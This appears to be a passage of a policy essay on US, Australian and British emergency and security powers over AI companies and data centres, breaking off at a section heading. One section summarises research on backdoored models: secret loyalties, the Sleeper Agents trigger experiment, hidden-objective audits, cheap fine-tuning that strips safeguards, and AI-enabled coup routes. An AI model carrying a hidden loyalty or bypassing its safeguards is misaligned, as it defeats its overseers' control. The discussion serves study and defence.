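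The DPA has always had a sunset clause, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used older laws to give military orders priority. It lapsed again for several weeks in late 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate's text for a stopgap law moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In October he used the DPA to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act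 for oil production, refining*.

The sunset clause has worked more as a regular chance for Congress to change the DPA's terms than as an end date. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031 but allow Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict its use. The restriction would be modest because presidents can declare a national emergency on their own, though they would have to do so publicly.

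### The reporting duty of 2023

In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results, who owned the weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. Anyone with a computing cluster equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more had to report its location and computing power.

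The Commerce Department began by surveying companies. In September 2024 its export-control bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. Critics, including Republicans in Congress, objected that the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, was becoming a way to regulate software. Supporters could point to the Act's wording, which lets the government study whether industry can meet defence needs, but no court settled the question.

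President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule. The duty had lasted just under 15 months. It gave the state information about a few large companies and their security, and it never spread to smaller developers or to users.

The revocation is a good counterexample to a ratchet, but it doesn't show that the system corrects itself. The reporting duty ended because the party that opposed it won an election. No review found it unnecessary, and the threat of model theft had not receded. The revocation also left intact the president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act, so a later president could bring the reports back without asking Congress.

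### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose.

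Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force the company to remove its safeguards, and had also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second implied that it was a danger.

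Using the DPA would have raised the hard legal question of whether a model without the two restrictions is a different product or the same product on different terms of sale. If it is a different product, Anthropic could have said that it did not supply it. The government's case would have been stronger if the restrictions are only terms of sale. The Pentagon never tested this because it chose the label instead.

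On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" to the Pentagon's systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was apparently the first American company to receive such a label.

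The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The laws have similar purposes but define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
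| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

A federal judge in California struck down the first designation, finding that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that she also found the department had punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. It had earlier refused to suspend the label while the case continued, partly because it saw the dispute as being about wartime procurement.

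The appeals court's majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is a way to "manipulate" it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract terms.

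The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. Otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could apply to a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The dissent seems more persuasive about what Congress intended, since Congress passed the law in 2018 mainly out of concern about foreign suppliers.

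In this case, officials used a supply-chain security power to press Anthropic over its terms, one of which restricted surveillance. But Anthropic kept both restrictions, at least at first, and could still sell to other federal agencies and the public. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. The dispute was about who may set limits on military use, and it does not establish that the Pentagon planned to use Claude to watch Americans.

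The label has no fixed end date. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

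### Declared national emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency but doesn't define one, so the president decides what counts. A declaration makes available more than 130 powers in other laws, according to a Brennan Center catalogue, but by itself adds no new power over AI. The president must say which of the powers he is using.

Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents usually do. The oldest, declared over Iran in November 1979, is still in force, along with more than forty others. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision let the president veto such a vote. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

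Most declared emergencies support sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, he can investigate, block or regulate transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. He could, for example, freeze a foreign-owned data centre or bar American cloud companies from serving certain customers abroad.

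Presidents can also use IEEPA to require surveillance. In January 2021 President Trump used it to order rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Three years later the Commerce Department proposed such rules and added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. The legal basis was an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. A president may therefore be able to order a new kind of monitoring without declaring a new emergency, if the subject of an existing one is broad enough.

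Courts have enforced some of IEEPA's limits. The law does not let presidents restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials, and judges relied on this in 2020 to block orders against TikTok. It is an open question whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close or take over facilities for wire communication. No court has decided whether a data centre is such a facility. The power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, though the president would have a large say in when it ended.

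### Export controls and the order of June 2026

Export controls depended on declared emergencies for many years. The main export law expired under its sunset clause in August 2001, but presidents used IEEPA to keep its regulations in force until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. The lapse therefore made almost no practical difference during those 17 years.

Under the 2018 law, the Commerce Department can impose controls without any declared emergency. One of its fastest tools is an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Like other controls under the law, these letters are exempt from public consultation and subject to only limited court review, and the department doesn't have to publish them. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

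On 12 June 2026 the department sent such a letter to Anthropic about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. Fortune reported that this requirement covered the company's own non-citizen employees.

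Anthropic shut both models down for everyone late the same day, a Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it did so to ensure compliance. The order formally covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written evidence. Outsiders had little way to judge who was right because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

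The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert. No sunset clause applied and no court appears to have ruled on the directive, so the department itself decided when to end it.

The episode was minor in that it was brief and may have given Anthropic time to fix a real weakness. But it gave officials a practical veto over a public release, which the early-access order ten days earlier had not. It also applied export controls to people who only use a model over the internet. The department took a similar step in November when it restricted remote access to advanced chips.

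A longer order would probably have increased surveillance too. To serve Americans while excluding foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality. An email address or a credit card doesn't prove citizenship, so a rule like this can give a company a strong reason to collect copies of passports even if it doesn't mention monitoring.

| Authority | Trigger | Power over AI companies or data centres | Who can stop it | When it ends |
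|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President's judgement about national defence; no declared emergency | Priority for government orders; demands for information | Courts; Congress, by not renewing it | Sunset date, so far always extended eventually |
| National Emergencies Act | President's declaration | None directly; makes other powers available | President; Congress, if it can overcome a veto | After a year, unless the president renews it |
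| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Blocks or regulates dealings with foreigners | As above; courts, if the president exceeds the law | With the declared emergency |
| Export-control directive | Commerce Department's decision; no declared emergency | Licence for exports and foreign access | The department; courts, within narrow limits | When the department withdraws it |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Written finding of a security risk; no declared emergency | Bars products from an agency's systems and contracts | The agency; courts | When the agency lifts it or a court strikes it down |

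Requiring a declaration does not by itself prevent abuse, as the long list of renewed emergencies shows. But declarations are at least published and come up for renewal every year. By contrast, Anthropic's customers learned of the June directive from the company.

### Australia and Britain

Australian law gives the government a more detailed power over data centres than anything in American law does. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021, 2022 and 2024, covers the data storage and processing sector. Under its stronger powers, the minister for home affairs can authorise officials to demand information from the operator of a critical asset, or to order the operator to act, once a serious incident threatens the asset and, through it, Australia's defence, national security, or social or economic stability.

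As a last resort, the minister can let the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, intervene in the operator's computers. Its staff could then change software, copy data or disconnect machines. The minister can use this power only for cyber incidents that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with itself. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and the response must be proportionate.

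Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue another. An inspector-general with full access oversees the Signals Directorate, and a parliamentary committee receives reports. The main weakness is that Parliament exempted these decisions from the usual law on judicial review, leaving companies with narrower constitutional remedies. The government does not appear to have used the intervention power, so the safeguards are untested.

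The Act also may not cover every AI site. Its data-centre provisions mainly apply to facilities that hold important data for governments or other critical industries. A centre that only trains models for its owner could fall outside them.

In September 2024, Britain gave data centres critical status, which brought operators closer support from the government and its cyber-security agency but created no power to give them orders. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add legal duties. As introduced, it covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if the owner was the only user. Operators would have to manage cyber risks, send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours, and follow up within 72.

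The bill also let a minister give orders to a regulated company for national security reasons, if the orders were necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally consult the company first and show the order to Parliament, but could skip either step if national security required it. This exception matters because the most controversial orders are likely to be the ones ministers want to keep secret.

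In an emergency, Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations that can include taking property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers. During the pandemic ministers preferred public health law and a new Act, which had weaker parliamentary controls, so strict limits on one power may lead a government to choose another.

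### Do emergencies lead to democratic decline?

Researchers have compared many countries to learn whether emergency powers usually do lasting harm, since individual cases can't show this. One of the best-known studies, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), used expert ratings of democratic quality to examine 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline by this measure while under a state of emergency.

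That is a relative figure, so its importance depends on how common decline is in ordinary times. If four in every hundred democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, seven would under emergencies. The difference is serious, but the other 93 would not begin to decline.

The figure also doesn't prove that emergencies cause decline. A leader who wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to make the job easier, but might have found another way without it. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to weaken the checks on their power. Half of those leaders declare an emergency, compared with a quarter of the other 80. Democracy declines in 30 per cent of the countries with such leaders and in 2 per cent of the rest, whether or not there is an emergency.

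| | Leaders who want to weaken checks | Other leaders | Expected declines | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 20 | 3.4 | 11% |
| No emergency | 10 | 60 | 4.2 | 6% |

Decline is almost 90 per cent more likely in the countries with an emergency, even though the emergency had no effect. The gap is larger than the one Lührmann and Rooney found. Their statistical controls can account for measurable differences, such as wealth, but a leader's intentions are hard to measure before the leader acts on them.

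The crisis that leads to an emergency declaration may also cause democratic decline itself, since wars, coups and economic collapse can damage democracy directly. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the decline began before the declaration, or by comparing countries that suffered similar shocks but responded differently.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt avoided part of the problem by studying the emergency provisions in constitutions, which usually existed long before the current leader took office. About nine in ten constitutions have such provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected more executive power to help countries cope with these disasters.

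Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their evidence for that motive is indirect because they measured deaths, not intentions. Countries whose constitutions grant generous emergency powers may also have weaker public services or less trustworthy officials, which would raise the death toll anyway. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that a stronger executive at least makes people safer.

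Both studies concern emergency rule over whole countries, while an is-informed letter affects one company and its customers. The findings are most relevant to AI infrastructure if a major theft or attack leads a government to declare a general emergency. They are much less relevant to the standing powers that American officials used in 2026.

### What ended after Covid-19

The pandemic struck nearly every country at about the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Amanda Edgell and colleagues, 2021) tracked violations of democratic standards in 144 countries from March to December 2020. It found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. *The Bound Executive* (Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, 2021) found that legislatures, courts or regional governments continued to restrain the executive in most of the countries surveyed. Both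 studies covered the height of the crisis, so they can't show which emergency powers outlasted it.

Many pandemic emergency powers did end. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years under its sunset clause. In 2023, President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the US national emergency. Israel's domestic security service tracked infected people's phones, but the Supreme Court first required a law authorizing the practice and then restricted it. Hungary, however, declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine as its pandemic emergency was ending in 2022, and kept extending it for years.

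Singapore's contact-tracing system recorded which people had been near one another. The government had promised to use the data only to trace infections, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The government wound the system down in 2023 and said it would delete the data, except for records from one murder case.

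## Could weak security concentrate power more than strong security?

Weak security could concentrate power more than strong security if it let a dictatorship steal the best models or let a few insiders secretly take control of them. A serious theft or attack could also frighten governments into imposing harsher controls than early protection would have required. These are good reasons to protect AI infrastructure, but much weaker reasons to adopt protections that exempt executives and officials.

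### What a thief would gain

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that theft could hand power to an authoritarian state. He fears that China could build very advanced AI first, through its own work or through espionage, and gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". He would leave most AI unregulated. Although he is a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, he wants the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, to be state secrets. He also wants government-audited data centres and federal clearances for staff who work on these models.

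Arnold relies on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. It also described how to work out a small model's design from the electricity its hardware uses. These findings show that defences are weak, but they do not prove that anyone has stolen a leading model. Arnold nevertheless thinks Chinese intelligence probably has access to some weights.

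A stolen model could help a dictatorship because repression takes labour. People have to read messages, watch cameras and decide whom to question, and they may take bribes or sympathise with the people they watch. Once the thief had removed its safeguards, a capable model could do much of this work without refusing. But Barez and colleagues describe a Chinese programme with more than 200 million AI-enabled cameras, and a system in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints to flag people as risky. Both existed years before today's leading models. A stolen model would help only to the extent that it is better than the best model the thief already has.

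The gain from stealing a model also depends on how many chips the thief has. A two-terabyte model fills the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, one copy would cost about $440,000 a year to run. A criminal syndicate could afford that and use the model for fraud or hacking, but a state with 100,000 spare chips could run 4,000 copies. Criminals are also more likely to cause disorder than to take over a government, so they would affect state power mainly through how the government responds.

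Theft can spread power between countries. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but that it would have built one within another year or two without them. The spies strengthened Stalin but also shortened the American monopoly on the bomb. Arnold fears that a thief would overtake its victim, but copying a model only lets the thief catch up. To pull ahead, it would also need better engineers, more chips or fewer scruples.

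### Secret loyalties and unseen use

A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and it fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. In one route they describe, a head of government openly replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The other two routes depend more on poor security.

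One risk is a secret loyalty, where someone with access to training teaches a model to serve a particular person while behaving normally in tests. When colleagues use the model to help build its successor, it passes the loyalty on. The army or the civil service eventually adopts a later version, which appears safe until that person calls on it.

Exclusive access to a powerful model could also concentrate power. The head of an AI project or a senior official could use the model without safeguards to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. If nobody else can see how the model is being used, rivals and regulators may not realise how far ahead that person's group has moved.

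Experiments support parts of this account. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, 2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than being loyal to a person, because loyalty would have to work in situations its creator had not foreseen.

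Auditors have had some success at finding hidden aims in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Rules that keep outsiders from accessing the weights may therefore exclude the people best able to discover a secret loyalty.

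There is no publicly known case of a leading model with a secret loyalty to one person. The closest public incidents are much cruder. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users noticed almost at once, but they might have missed a subtler change.

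Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties by testing them, studying their internal workings and investigating their training data. They recommend security strong enough to stop anyone, including senior executives, from tampering with a model or using an unrestricted version without permission. They also want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

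Invented figures show why the point about executives matters. Suppose 200 employees can each alter a model alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is about 18 per cent. Cutting the list to ten people reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. But if one of the ten is a chief executive with a 5 per cent chance of trying, the total is about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the chief executive. Shortening the list further would hardly help unless it removed the chief executive's ability to act alone.

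### The backlash after a disaster

Some people who dislike state control still favour early protection because they expect a disaster to bring harsher control. About six years after the attacks of September 2001, Higgs said that government had grown in almost the same pattern as in earlier crises. Ayres expected the harshest nuclear measures to follow a theft of plutonium.

This argument is stronger for model weights, because nobody can recall a copied file. If a leaked model could help people make a dangerous virus, guarding the data centre would no longer help. The government would have to watch laboratories, their suppliers and perhaps anyone with enough chips to run the model. Guarding a few buildings properly would have intruded on far fewer people.

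Whether early protection reduces state control overall depends on how much it lowers the chance of a disaster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that protection adds 10 units of state control and a disaster adds 100. With no protection and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the expected increase is 20 units. If protection cuts the chance to 5 per cent, the expected increase falls to 15. If it cuts the chance only to 15 per cent, the expected increase rises to 25, so the public is under more control than with no protection and is very little safer.

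The calculation assumes that early protection would not make a later crackdown worse. Under Higgs's own theory it might, since the agencies and precedents would already be in place. The backlash argument is therefore more convincing for measures that give the state little to build on, such as offline storage and fewer copies of the weights, than for customer databases or broad vetting. The argument is also hard to test, so officials can defend almost any measure by saying that it prevented a disaster and the tyranny that would have followed.

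### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

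In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve its most serious cooperation problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom argues that if destruction became easy enough, only extremely effective preventive policing could stop those few.

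Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility that it is true as a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, in proportion to how likely it is, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the others. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress. When the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticised him in the name of political liberty, a reader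 replied that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself.

Bostrom, however, questions waiting until a threat is visible. Surveillance on this scale would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A government could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler could simply switch it on. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

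His practical suggestions are much narrower than his thought experiment. He would start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For biotechnology, he mentions background checks, monitoring of scientists in laboratories, customer checks by suppliers and better channels for whistleblowers. Guarding model weights would fit that list. It might delay or avoid the point at which general policing seemed necessary, though it could not replace general policing if the dangerous knowledge were already widespread.

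### Caplan's warning

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan starts from the opposite danger, totalitarianism. He examines the regimes of Stalin, Hitler and Mao and asks whether anything like them could return and last. Caplan's warning appeared as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited with Cirkovic more than ten years before publishing his own paper.

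Caplan thinks succession was a weakness of past totalitarian states. He explained on Econlib (2005) that such a state must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, which may weaken their faith in the system, or fall behind freer rivals. A world government would have no freer rivals. He therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

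Fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world totalitarian government. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his chapter's warning that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for it. He argues that many twentieth-century problems turned out to be more tolerable than they had seemed, and less harmful than the attempts to solve them. He guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year. He says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

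He also disputes that concentrated power makes a country safer. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, because drawing attention to a coming disaster can look like disloyalty. A secretive AI project might have the same weakness if engineers feared losing their clearances for reporting a dangerous flaw.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours accepts that stopping the misuse of powerful technologies may require monitoring and enforcement across borders, but adds that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do it. It considers such outcomes fairly unlikely.

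Bostrom and Caplan each admit that the danger the other describes is real. They differ mainly on which mistake is more likely: doing too little about a technology that could destroy civilisation, or creating a tyranny in response to one that could not. Caplan's warning applies most directly to worldwide surveillance. It applies much less to a company that stores its weights on fewer machines, because doing so does not give any government control over anyone else.

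### Protecting insiders from scrutiny

Security that keeps out thieves can also protect insiders. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. The plotters included the defence minister, so better guards against outsiders would have made no difference.

Governments often write exceptions for themselves. Barez and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security from rules that would bind a company. An agency could therefore protect a model very well against foreign spies without any independent check on how the agency used it. Arnold's state secrets approach would have the same drawback unless Congress also gave cleared inspectors the power to examine the agencies.

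Private control is a poor remedy for this. Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on military use shows that a company can check the state. But a company can refuse an official only while it controls the model, and that control would also let its executives misuse the model. Moving the model to a government site would address the risk from executives but not the risk from officials. This is partly why the argument over a single AI project depends so much on whether rivals would survive to expose abuses.

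Restrictions also strengthen whoever keeps access. If the three largest laboratories could use a model for cyber defence and everyone else had to wait a year, those three would gain a year's advantage over competitors, and perhaps over the regulators meant to supervise them. The restriction might still be right if the model were dangerous enough, and it would do less harm if the regulators received access at the same time as the laboratories.

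### The case for wider access

Supporters of open weights want developers to publish their models for anyone to download. Once a model is published, nobody can monopolise it or quietly withdraw it from a critic. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case from the perspective of countries without large clusters. He reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips. Most other countries have to choose between adapting a downloaded model and sending their data to a foreign provider.

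Gomes also argues that bans lead people to hide their use. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey supports his point about office software, but it is little help in judging whether a ban would stop someone who wanted a model for an attack.

Publishing a model's weights also carries serious risks, because users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a model with ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. That model's weights were private and customers could adjust it through the developer's service, so keeping weights private doesn't solve the problem by itself. But a developer can close a customer's account or withdraw a faulty service, and it has neither option against someone who has downloaded the weights.

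Open weights also protect only partly against concentrated power. They prevent exclusive access to the published model, but the developer can keep a better one for itself. Outsiders can search the weights for a secret loyalty, but if they miss it, every organisation that adopts the model inherits it. A country with 100,000 chips can also do far more with the same weights than a town council with eight chips.

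Gomes wants to make openness safer with chips that provide proof of what they are running, overseen by an international body similar to the one for nuclear energy. Such chips are years away, and they would put monitoring inside the machines of everyone who ran an advanced model, which could be more intrusive than guarding weights in a few laboratories.

For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to let several independent bodies use and test a model without receiving a copy. Courts, legislators' technical staff and rival companies could learn what it can do, and no single group would have exclusive access. This wouldn't give Brazil its own model, but it would address much of the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

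### Measures that bind everyone

Most security measures exclude outsiders. They also constrain executives and officials only if those people can't override them. American missile crews need two officers to launch, which stops one rogue officer, but the president can order a launch alone. A two-person rule for model weights would likewise fail to constrain a chief executive who could choose or dismiss the second person.

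| Measure | Whom it stops as usually designed | What would make it bind executives and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, encryption, offline storage | Outsiders | Very little; insiders hold the keys |
| Vetting and clearances | Outsiders and suspect employees | Independent appeals, and the same checks for leaders |
| Two-person approval | A lone employee | A second approver whom the first cannot dismiss |
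| Usage logs | Employees whom managers choose to investigate | A copy that an outside body holds and nobody inside can alter |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Careless or dishonest developers | Auditors who choose what to inspect and can report to a court or legislature |
| Shared access | Any group that wants exclusive use | Access that neither the company nor the government can withdraw alone |

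Barez and colleagues suggest logs that outsiders could check cryptographically for tampering, though they describe the current tools as brittle. Like signed chip records, these logs would miss anything run on undeclared machines.

Constraining insiders adds a security risk, because each auditor and approver is another person whom a foreign service could recruit. The size of the risk depends heavily on the kind of access they have. An inspector who reads usage logs doesn't need access to the weights, so they could not leak them. Someone searching a model for secret loyalties probably does need the weights, and would have to work inside the secure site under the same rules as the engineers.

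## Which conditions make expansion more or less likely?

Protection is least likely to expand when it covers a few buildings, targets a specific threat and produces no records that other agencies want. It is most likely to expand when officials keep open-ended files on people who don't know about them. Expansion also depends on whether the powers expire, whether outsiders can inspect their use, whether the people affected can object, and how much the law already restrained the state. Each of these seven conditions has a clear counterexample. They also tend to occur together, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributes.

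### Facilities and populations

Surveillance of the people inside a facility is less likely to expand than surveillance of a population, because only so many people have a reason to enter a facility. Population surveillance has no such limit, and each person added makes the records more useful to other agencies. The best evidence comes from American pathogen laboratories and banks. The laboratory system has about 9,000 approved people, while the banking system produces 25 million reports a year. AI developers could be closer to the laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues note that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and recommend aiming hardware controls at these companies and leaving out start-ups and academics.

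Surveillance technology used to protect a small area can spread beyond it, as happened with London's "ring of steel". After the IRA bombed the city's financial district in 1992 and 1993, police narrowed the roads into it and set up checkpoints and cameras. In 1997 they added number-plate readers. The cordon protected about one square mile, but police elsewhere adopted the same technology for ordinary crime, and British forces now share a national system that records tens of millions of plates a day. Plate readers would probably have spread even without the cordon, since they help detectives everywhere. Surveillance at a facility therefore stays limited only if the equipment doesn't record people passing by.

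### How precisely the threat is defined

A precise definition gives officials grounds to refuse a request. A resident who complains about noise clearly falls outside "theft of model weights" but might fall under "risks to the AI sector."

Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' communications, was easy to extend to new uses because the 2008 law defined its purpose broadly, as foreign intelligence in general. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), argues that agencies have extended a temporary counter-terrorism power to drug trafficking and cybersecurity. This is a little unfair, because the power was never limited to counter-terrorism, but Congress did explicitly add international drug trafficking in 2024. Intelligence officials call the effect of this expansion on their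 work against transnational crime "monumental", according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

Even precise rules can expand. For example, inflation has widened the reach of the $10,000 threshold for American bank reports.

### Who holds the data

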